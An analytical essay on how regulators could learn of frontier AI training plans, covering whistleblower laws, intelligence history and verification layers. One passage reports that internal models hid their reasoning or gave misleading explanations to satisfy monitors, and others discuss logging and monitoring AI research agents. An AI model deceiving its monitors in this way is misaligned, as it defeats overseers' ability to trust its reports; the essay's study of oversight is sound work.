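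Two researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its reported interest in putting advertisements in ChatGPT, which she feared would push the company to maximise the time people spent on it. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that OpenAI had already said it was exploring new sources of income, so Hitzig's essay was a warning about the likely effects of a commercial plan that was partly public. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to let principles guide actions. As reported, his letter was a general warning that outsiders could neither confirm nor refute.

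Later that year David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major models. In the passages thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson says that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that the problem is their culture as well as their rules. He must have known a great deal about models that OpenAI had finished, but he chose to disclose a judgement about how the company works. That judgement is useful to a regulator deciding whether to trust OpenAI's promises, but not to one that wants to know the date of OpenAI's next training run.

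The closest thing to a disclosure about future training was an Axios report published on 24 November 2026, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to stop training new models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a hostile summary of the same report, adds that others thought the problems of control could be solved. The report thus revealed a dispute over plans, but neither summary mentions a particular training run, a size or a date.

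The companies' replies confirmed little. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic's next pre-training run would wait until January. The announcement fits the report well, and readers who took the report seriously would have been right to raise their odds of a delay. But the announcement doesn't show that the sources knew a delay was coming. The two dozen sources also don't count as two dozen independent observations, because people in the same company attend the same meetings and repeat the same rumours.

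In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees signed a statement that came closer to describing what companies were aiming for. They claimed that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and developers have largely confirmed this.

### When AI systems do more of the research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, so the figures are better evidence of a rapid change than of its exact size.

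If one supervisor and a group of AI agents can do the work of ten engineers, nine fewer people know the details. In the earlier table, where each person has a 1% chance of telling, reducing the number who know a plan from 300 to 30 cuts the chance of a disclosure from 95% to 26%. The details of data and rewards would probably be the first that people no longer see, because a company can hand that work to AI agents while its managers keep control of budgets and schedules.

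Scher thinks this makes covert projects much more dangerous. Most AI research now needs both experts and chips, and outsiders can look for either. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips, and perhaps not many. He cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Mulligan also accepts that intelligence from human sources loses value overall as fewer people have access to secrets, but maintains that each remaining source could still be decisive.

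Automation may also leave better records of what managers want, because they usually give AI agents written instructions, whereas they might have explained a project to an engineer in conversation. Scher and Thiergart propose that AI systems used to develop algorithms keep logs of what they do and observe, and that a trusted verifier have access to those logs. Scher points out that people object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. An auditor with the logs could search a year of instructions for any mention of a new run, which would be impossible with spoken conversations.

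The logs would be useful only to the extent that they were complete, and a developer could run other agents on chips that no verifier knows about. An AI system's account of its work may also be unreliable. According to IBTimes UK, Axios's sources described internal models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. An auditor would therefore do better to rely on the instructions people gave and the jobs that ran than on the agents' explanations.

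As long as people decide what to train next, someone at the company will know the plan. But an automated company could limit that knowledge to a handful of executives, who have the most to lose from disclosing it and would be the hardest for inspectors to question in private.

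## Legal protection for people who report on AI developers

An engineer who discloses a training plan can lose her job, her shares in the company and sometimes her right to stay in the country. Whistleblower laws reduce that risk by forbidding employers to punish people for certain reports. Most of these laws cover reports of harm or a broken rule, and someone who reports a planned training run often can't show either. MIRI's draft treaty would protect reports of "planned violations", but current American laws are much less clear about violations that haven't happened yet.

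### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain reports, or from blocking those reports by contract. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which contains the law's text, shows that the term is limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to a death. This definition covers safety staff but probably excludes most people who allocate compute or build datasets, who may be the first to hear about a future training run. It also excludes contractors, because they aren't employees.

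A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, because a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. The definition includes risks from developing a model, so a report about a run that hasn't started could qualify. But the employee would have to explain how a model that doesn't exist yet poses a specific danger. That might be possible for a reinforcement learning run that rewards a model for designing pathogens, but it would be very hard for ordinary pre-training, where even the developer doesn't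 know what abilities will appear.

The other ground is that the developer "has violated" SB 53, and a plan to violate it doesn't obviously count.

SB 53 protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Anthropic allows its staff to talk to the METR evaluators in its offices, but SB 53 gives the staff no separate right to do so.

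Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, where the standard is lower because an employee needs only an honest belief. The company must send her monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any she has accused. Anonymity may not help much when only a few people know about a plan, because the company then has few people to suspect.

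If the company punishes a covered employee, she can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case is pending.

Employees outside the definition can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact. It protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency or a manager, but not those who report a public danger that breaks no law. An infrastructure engineer who reports concerns about a lawful training run therefore has less protection than a safety researcher who reports the same concerns.

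In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nevertheless calls SB 53 a step forward, partly because developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can do this with a permanent workplace notice or a yearly written notice.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its whistleblower section, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, copies most of the one in California's SB 53, including the narrow definition of a covered employee. It adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient of reports. Both laws impose the same duty to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, including monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois channel as an improvement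 on California's law.

The more important difference is in Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends. Under that act, employees in any role can tell a government agency about an "activity, policy, or practice" that they believe in good faith breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A decision to start a training run could plausibly count as a policy or an activity, although no court appears to have considered the question. SB 315 adds protection for good-faith reports of violations of the AI law itself, without restricting who may receive them.

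New York, by contrast, removed protections it had already enacted. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, protected employees who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general, and it counted contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as employees. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version she signed in March 2026 removed these protections entirely. The state's general labour law still protects workers, including independent contractors, who report suspected violations or substantial and specific dangers to the public.

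### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is the only one of these laws in force that plainly covers breaches that haven't happened yet. The information it covers includes reasonable suspicions about potential breaches that are "very likely to occur". The directive also counts a lawful act as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule. A developer might commit this kind of breach by deliberately not estimating a training run's compute so that it wouldn't have to notify the European Commission.

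Article 87 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*) applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. This has given whistleblowers explicit protection since 2 August 2026. According to Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers, the Directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. The working relationship has to come under EU law, but citizenship doesn't matter. An engineer in California with a California contract therefore has no protection under the Directive, even if her employer sells its models in Europe.

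A whistleblower can report to her employer, to a public authority or to both at once. Before going to the press, she normally has to report through one of those channels and wait up to three months for a proper response, or six in exceptional cases. She can skip this step if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that the authorities would collude with the company.

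Three months is long enough for a developer to complete the 90-day run in the earlier examples while the engineer waits for an answer.

The Directive works through national laws, which vary in strength. Every member state had adopted one by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found weaknesses in several countries' protections against retaliation. They also think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. It might therefore not protect someone who reports a plan to train a model for the company's own researchers.

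Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025) reports that the Commission's AI Office launched its own reporting tool on 24 November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can stay anonymous, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This partly solves the usual problem with anonymous tips, because officials can ask for the name of a compute job or the date of a reservation and then demand the company's records.

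For its first eight months, the tool offered secrecy but no explicit legal protection. Karl Koch, who co-wrote the guide, said in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that existing product safety rules might have protected some users. He also compared the tool to US practice, where regulators accept tips from abroad but can do little to protect the people who send them. The engineer in California is in much the same position if she writes to the AI Office, because SB 53 doesn't include EU bodies among its recipients either.

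### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, when they report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act.

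The bill covers violations of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI development "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. The word "may" lets this apply to plans, since a company can fail to respond to a danger before it causes harm. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as whether the person acted in good faith. The bill's wording is slightly stricter because the person's belief must also be reasonable, but they wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken a law.

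Someone who won a retaliation case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights, and the company couldn't force her into private arbitration first.

The bill has not advanced since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page last updated in June 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

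### An engineer and a broken promise

Suppose an engineer prepares pre-training data at a large developer in San Francisco. In its published safety framework, the company promises not to start any run above 10^26 FLOP until outside reviewers have examined the plan. In February 2027 she sees that a run three times that size is scheduled for 1 March, and a colleague tells her that nobody has contacted any reviewers. No law requires the review or prohibits the run.

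SB 53 makes a promise of this kind enforceable, because a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't follow its own framework. If the company starts the run on 1 March without a review, it breaks state law. The engineer could then report the violation under section 1102.5, even though she isn't a covered employee.

In February her position is much weaker. The company hasn't violated anything yet and could still call the reviewers. Her best argument is probably that the company has already misled the public, since SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with a framework. If the company announced on 10 February that it was following its framework in full, she might reasonably believe the announcement was untrue at the time. The company could answer that it still meant to hold the review, and the law exempts statements made reasonably and in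 good faith.

The company can also avoid the violation simply by changing its framework. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If it deleted the promise on 28 February and started the run the next day, it could wait until 30 March to tell anyone. By then the example cluster would have done about 10^26 FLOP of training. The engineer would have no violation to report, even though she would know that the public was relying on a promise the company had deleted.

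If the promise had appeared only in a blog post, as with Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training until January, SB 53 would not oblige the company to keep it. It would matter only if the company had made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and a promise that was honest at the time isn't false because the company later changes its mind. (Promises to investors or customers may be different, since misleading them can break securities or consumer law.)

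| Law | What could protect her before the run starts | What could protect her afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California | A misleading statement the company has already made | The breach of its framework |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | A good-faith belief that the run is a specific danger | The same, and from 2028 the breach of its framework |
| EU, if she works under a European contract | A likely breach of the AI Act | A likely or actual breach of the AI Act |
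| Proposed federal law | An inadequate response to a specific danger | The same |

The Illinois entry changes in 2028 because developers there don't have to write or follow a framework until January of that year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

In Europe the timing would not be a problem for her, since a run scheduled for next month is very likely to occur. But the AI Act doesn't require the review either. She would be protected if the plan also violated the Act, for example by training above the threshold without notifying the Commission. Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity for a powerful model as another example of a breach that someone could safely report.

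Under the Illinois act and the federal bill, she would have to connect the missing review to a danger. If the company justified its promise by warning that models of this size could help people build weapons, she could cite that warning as her reason for believing that an unreviewed run was dangerous. She would have much less support for that belief if the company had given no reason for its promise.

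### Contracts, secrets, shares and visas

Developers' employment contracts normally forbid staff to disclose confidential information. SB 53 overrides these clauses for covered employees, but only for reports that the law protects. An unprotected report, such as one about a lawful run with no specific danger, may therefore breach the contract. An engineer has to judge whether the law protects her report before she makes it, probably without a lawyer who understands AI training. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, supporters of the federal bill argue that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements already discourage people from reporting, and 22 groups signed a letter backing the bill. The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements was about clauses of this kind.

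Trade-secret law has a similar gap. A training plan is probably a trade secret, since a competitor would pay to know the run's size, date and data. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This doesn't protect someone who suspects only a broken promise. EU law lets a whistleblower disclose a trade secret if the disclosure is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. Under either rule, the engineer would be wise to report the run's date and size and leave out the data mixture.

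Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares that they earn gradually by staying, and they usually lose the rest when they leave. Suppose the engineer earns a salary of $400,000 a year and would receive another $1.2 million in shares over the next two years. If the company fires her and she is out of work for a year, double back pay under the federal bill would be $800,000 on her salary alone. She would have to persuade a court that the lost shares also count, and shares in a private company are hard to value. SB 53 allows covered employees to seek a temporary court order to keep their jobs, which would be worth more to her because she would continue earning her shares.

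An engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual kind for skilled foreign workers, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. The federal bill would make her wait 180 days for a decision from the Labor Department before she could go to federal court, so she might win her job back long after she had to leave the country.

Contractors remain the largest group that California doesn't protect, even though some of them write the tasks for future training runs. Another Illinois bill defined "employee" to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on a model's risks, but the law that Illinois enacted doesn't include them.

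### What company policies add

A company can offer more protection than the law requires, so its own policy matters most to people the law doesn't protect. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to a process for staff to anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. That is close to what the engineer needs, because she wouldn't have to show that anyone had broken a law. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Under OpenAI's policy, reports go to the company's own lawyers.

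Permission to criticise a company doesn't include permission to reveal its plans. An employee could say publicly that Anthropic was moving too fast without breaching confidentiality, but the date of its next training run would still be confidential. Companies can also rewrite their policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and an employee who relied on an old version might have no legal remedy.

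### The case against broader protection

There are good reasons not to close these gaps by protecting anyone who reports any training plan to anyone. A full plan could help a competitor or a hostile state build the same model, and a foreign agent inside the company could claim to be a whistleblower when caught. If the run was meant to teach a model to find software flaws, publishing a description of it might help criminals more than it helped the public.

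Mistaken reports are also likely, because most employees see only part of a project. Suppose that 1% of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top developers misread something each year and report it, and that two other people report a real violation. Only two of the 52 reports, about 4%, would be right. A mistaken report does little harm if it goes to an official who can check the job against the company's schedule. It does far more harm if a newspaper publishes it, because the company can answer it only by disclosing the true plan. An employee who expects to be fired may also make a report to protect herself. Under SB 53 the company can still dismiss her for unrelated reasons, but it needs strong evidence, and managers may decide that it isn't worth the risk.

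California's law deals with leaks mainly by limiting who receives employees' reports and what they can do with them. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish an annual summary of the reports, without details that could identify people or reveal secrets. Outsiders may be able to tell from the summary how often employees complain, but probably not what any company plans to train.

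Two services for AI employees try to catch mistakes before anyone makes a formal report. Koivula and Koch describe Third Opinion, run by Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative. It lets an employee put anonymous questions to a panel of experts without revealing confidential information. The other, Psst, stores an employee's report in encrypted form and can hold it until somebody else submits a similar one. Waiting for a second person filters out many errors, but it can also keep true reports from being passed on when few people know about a plan. If five people know and each has an independent 20% chance of submitting a report, the chance of at least one report is 67%, but the chance of at least two is only 26%.

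These protections are inadequate for secret government work. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The EU Directive does not cover national security matters. An engineer who learned of a worrying training run for an intelligence agency would need someone with a security clearance to report it to.

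American intelligence agencies have a procedure that could serve as a template. Under a 1998 law, an employee can take an urgent concern to the agency's inspector general, a cleared official who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the intelligence committees in Congress. A similar official for AI could receive a report about a planned training run and check it against the developer's schedule and budget, without revealing the plan to the public or the company's competitors.

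The weakness of the 1998 law is that one person can block a report. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. Lawmakers learned of it only because the inspector general wrote to them himself. An AI version would be safer if the official receiving a report had to notify a second body, such as a congressional committee, immediately. The deadlines would also have to be shorter than the law's 21 days, because the example cluster could perform 10^25 FLOP seven times over in that period.

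## Combining technical evidence with human reports

An insider's report is most useful when an official can check it against physical evidence, such as a power reading or a log of computing jobs. Physical evidence often has several plausible explanations, and an insider can say which one is right. Arms inspectors have worked with both kinds of evidence for decades. In two well-known cases, in the Soviet Union and Iraq, outsiders knew about certain buildings or equipment but disagreed about what they were for. Human sources revealed the true purpose in the Soviet case but helped to mislead outsiders about Iraq.

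### The Soviet Union and Iraq

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or producing biological weapons but allows work on germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. The same laboratory can do either, so compliance depends largely on what the work is for. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, recounts how the Soviet Union signed the convention and then built Biopreparat, a huge weapons research organisation that it pretended was civilian.

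In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The outbreak made Western governments suspicious, but they couldn't tell from an accident at one site how large the Soviet biological programme was or whether it was offensive or defensive.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described work on genetically engineered pathogens. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed that the effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. According to a University of Maryland presentation (2013), Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and supplied more details.

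Pasechnik's account gave the two governments something specific to ask about. Their ambassadors protested in May 1990, and in August the Soviet foreign minister replied, "We have no biological weapons." After long negotiations, British and American experts visited the sites in January 1991 and left even more suspicious. The defector's account and the visits supported each other, but the visits came 15 months after the account.

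Even these well-placed defectors had limited knowledge of the leadership's intentions. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about top-level decisions, although some picked up details from military scientists they worked with. Soviet leaders also deceived one another. Hoffman describes a letter of May 1990 in which the official overseeing the arms industry gave President Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme. A spy in Gorbachev's office could therefore have passed on misleading information in good faith.

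An Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He had made the story up, but American intelligence relied heavily on his reports without questioning him. Iraq had also been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while experts at the US Energy Department thought they were for ordinary artillery rockets. The Energy Department experts were right, but the US government presented both the laboratory and centrifuge claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before it invaded. Searchers later found no stockpiles of biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

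Analysts also used the engineer's story to interpret physical evidence that then seemed to confirm it. After the invasion, the CIA identified two captured trailers as mobile laboratories, partly because they resembled his description. Later investigators concluded that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons. An auditor who has heard that a model is for attacking hospitals could misread its training tasks in the same way. One precaution would be to have somebody who hasn't heard the allegation examine the tasks first.

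A decade earlier, outsiders had made the opposite mistake and underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite regular inspections, which concentrated on the sites it had declared. That failure led governments to strengthen inspections considerably, and it probably also made the later false claims easier to believe.

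### Where the comparison with AI fails

Baker thinks verifying AI treaties would plausibly resemble nuclear verification, in that inspectors would have to protect secrets, deal with well-resourced opponents, and track items with both peaceful and military uses. Writing in 2023, he expected states to be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a lower priority, though he thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

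AI training is harder to inspect than a weapons laboratory when the developer's records are missing, but potentially easier when they are complete. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test a laboratory for anthrax spores, but a training run leaves no such residue, and the next job on the chips overwrites whatever was in their memory. If the developer keeps a genuine training record, however, a verifier can recompute parts of the run months later, which no one can do with a batch of anthrax.

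An AI developer can also change the use of its product much faster than a vaccine factory can. A factory that switches to weapons needs different equipment to fill bombs or missiles, whereas a finished model can go to a new customer the same day. The Biological Weapons Convention established which purpose was illegal, but no treaty does that for AI training, so an insider might accurately describe a project's aim without showing that anyone had broken a rule.

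Dual-use sites can remain ambiguous even after such a disclosure. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had violated the convention, but Zilinskas reports that later Russian officials described it as purely defensive. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* says that Russia still has laboratories and expertise that it could apply to an offensive programme.

### How far a report should change the estimate

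Bayes' rule, which the earlier example of a flaw-finding model used, shows why human sources can matter so much. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a training run has a prohibited purpose. A monitor then raises an alarm that indicates only that training is taking place. If permitted and prohibited runs look alike to the monitor, the alarm is equally likely in both cases, and the probability stays at 5%. Even a classifier that detected training without error would not change the probability, because it would not detect the run's purpose.

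An employee then reports that the purpose is prohibited. The verifier estimates that it would receive such a report 20% of the time if the allegation were true and 2% of the time if it were false. The report is therefore ten times more likely if the purpose is prohibited, so the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. A second report of the same quality, from someone with separate knowledge, raises the odds to 100 to 19, or about 84%. If the second person is only repeating what the first one said, the probability remains about 34%.

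| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of a prohibited purpose |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm that indicates only "training" | 1 | 5% |
| One insider report | 10 | 34% |
| Two independent reports | 100 | 84% |
| Two reports of the same rumour | 10 | 34% |
| Two reports that partly share a source | 20 | 51% |
| One report, where false reports are five times as common | 2 | 10% |
| No report | 0.82 | 4% |

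The last row shows that the absence of reports is weak evidence that a developer has no prohibited project. If insiders report only a fifth of such projects, the verifier should expect no report in most cases, even when a prohibited project exists.

The ratio of ten is the most questionable number in the example, because nobody has measured how often employees of AI developers make true or false reports of this kind. Imperfect human sources can still be useful. During the Second World War, German officers questioned Soviet prisoners about germ warfare research, and Zilinskas finds that much of what they learned was worthwhile, though some of it was wrong.

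A verifier can judge whether two reports are independent by asking each person how they know. Someone who saw the reservation for the run should be able to give its date and number of chips, while someone who heard a rumour probably can't, or will give the same wrong detail as the other source.

Technical evidence can still change the estimate if it could contradict something the developer has declared. Suppose the developer said that a site would only serve customers, and the verifier judges that undeclared training there is five times as likely if the developer has a prohibited purpose as if it does not. A confirmed alarm then raises the probability of a prohibited purpose from 5% to about 21%. An independent insider report then raises it to about 72%, roughly double the probability that the report alone would have given.

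### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose a way to organise both kinds of evidence, in a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been through peer review. To show that a developer follows a rule on large-scale AI, a verifier has to establish four things:

- The developer has described its declared jobs accurately.
- Those jobs comply with the rule.
- The known clusters did no large undeclared jobs.
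- The developer has no large hidden clusters.

A violator will choose whichever method of evasion the verifier is least likely to detect. If a system would catch 95% of false job descriptions but only 40% of hidden clusters, a well-informed violator would build a hidden cluster and face a 40% chance of detection, which better checks on declared jobs wouldn't raise.

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar methods that, fully developed, could cover all four points. They identify six:

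| Layer | What it checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models that the chips ran | The chips have a design flaw or a deliberate back door |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared jobs | The taps miss some traffic or can't decrypt it |
| Physical sensors, with partial recomputation | Whether declared jobs are reproducible and account for the chips' power or time | Small jobs fit within the margin of error, or the developer forges a record |
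| Whistleblower programmes | Any of the four points, if someone knows of a violation and reports it | Only a few loyal people know |
| Interviews | Any of the four points, including contradictions that staff haven't noticed | The people who know lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Any of the four points, without the developer's cooperation | The developer's state protects its secrets well |

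For hidden clusters, the first three layers need additional methods, such as tracking chips from the factory or building chips that work only with a licence. Baker and colleagues treat the ordinary distinction between training and inference as a supplementary check because it is too coarse to fully establish any of the four points.

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, which seems fair for some pairs. A back door in the developer's chips wouldn't affect a power sensor that the verifier built. But if the verifier recomputed a job on the same type of chip, the back door could corrupt that result too. They suggest converting the code to run on the verifier's own hardware as a cross-check. The network taps and physical sensors also share a weakness, because both need trusted computers to analyse what they record.

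The three human layers are less independent of one another. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat all of them, although intelligence agencies may still be able to intercept its messages or break into its computers. Suppose each human layer catches half of all violations. Together they would miss one violation in eight if their failures were independent, but half if all three failed on the same well-guarded projects. In the second case, an independent sensor that caught half of the missed violations would help more than a fourth way of questioning staff.

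Human sources can also expose attempts to cheat the technical layers, because someone has to find the flaw in a chip, tamper with the sensor or alter the chip's design. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals. One academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could plausibly give most of them a way to report a government that sought their help with cheating. A developer that hid a data centre underwater to avoid satellites might need help from one of the few companies that know how to build one, and the company's staff could report it.

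One proposed procedure collects human and technical evidence in the same room. The developer loads information onto a computer, such as its training code and how it divides compute between projects. An employee reads the parts that concern her own work while representatives of both sides watch her but can't see the screen. She then tells the verifier whether what she read was true. The verifier never sees the files' contents, but takes a hash of them to confirm that the developer showed the employee the same information it declared elsewhere.

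The human layers could start soon because they need no new hardware. Developers will probably be able to evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Chip security may be the most expensive of these to fix, since replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

As AI systems take over more research, fewer people may know enough to report violations. As a possible substitute, Baker and colleagues mention requiring developers to train the AI systems that do their engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know about it.

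### From a report to an inspection, and sometimes to an acquittal

Nuclear inspectors already use human reports to decide where to look. National intelligence agencies voluntarily pass tips to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can then investigate a suspect site. Baker found no known major failures under the strongest version of this system. An earlier version, designed mainly for declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones, though all the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. (A failure that nobody has discovered wouldn't appear in this record.)

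For AI, a report could make random checks far more effective. In the earlier example, a developer hid data about nerve agents in ten of a run's million training steps, and 300 random checks had about a 0.3% chance of hitting one of them. Suppose the run lasted 90 days and an engineer remembers the day on which somebody swapped the data. That day contains about 11,000 steps, so 300 checks have a 24% chance of hitting one of the ten. If she remembers the hour, only about 460 steps remain, and the verifier can recompute them all.

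The verifier can act on an uncertain report without treating it as proof. Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses that begins with a request for clarification. The verifier can then investigate the suspicious project further, for example by sampling more of its jobs or interviewing more of its staff. If doubt remains, it can ask for access that the agreement wouldn't normally allow. In an extreme case, it could demand that the developer switch off some clusters during the investigation. If the chance that an accusation is true is 34%, a few questions and extra checks seem reasonable. Even at 84%, about one accusation in six would be false, which is a reason to prefer a temporary pause to a permanent penalty.

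Good records also protect a developer from a mistaken report. Suppose an employee sees 20,000 chips reserved for 60 days and reports that the company is secretly pre-training a new model. The company says the job is permitted reinforcement learning on a model it has already declared. The verifier checks that the job began from the declared model's weights rather than random ones. It recomputes several segments, confirms that the rewards match the declared task, and finds no unexplained chip time. If an innocent company could produce records this clean 95% of the time, but a guilty one only 5% of the time, the records would reduce the probability of guilt from 34% to about 3%, which is lower than the 5% estimated before the report.

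The same records would do little to clear a company accused of having a bad motive. If the employee had reported that the model was for a foreign intelligence agency, and the job would look the same for any customer, the records would leave the suspicion at 34%. The company would need to produce other evidence, such as its contracts.

Rewarding whistleblowers could lead to more false reports. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms an allegation. This should discourage people from making up allegations, but it would also favour reports about chips and data over reports about motives, which are much harder to confirm.

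### Rules on acts and rules on purpose

A verifier could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing rules that don't mention intentions. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI mostly takes this approach. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

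These are strict limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times as much as the agreement would allow. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. A developer that exceeded the limit would break the agreement whether it wanted to cure cancer or build weapons, so inspectors wouldn't have to determine what it intended.

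The limit on unmonitored chips fits the ban on large runs fairly well. At 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would pass the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so a small group could use unmonitored chips for some training that should have had approval.

The main objection is that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22. The 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in about three weeks instead of five years. A single discovery can also cut the compute needed sharply. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, reduced it by a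 factor of 7.2.

Scher and Thiergart write that the size of a pre-training run is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and expect that agreements may eventually have to focus on later training or inference. Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying a compute limit from showing that it prevents harm. Even if all six of their layers confirmed that a model stayed below a threshold, the model could still be dangerous.

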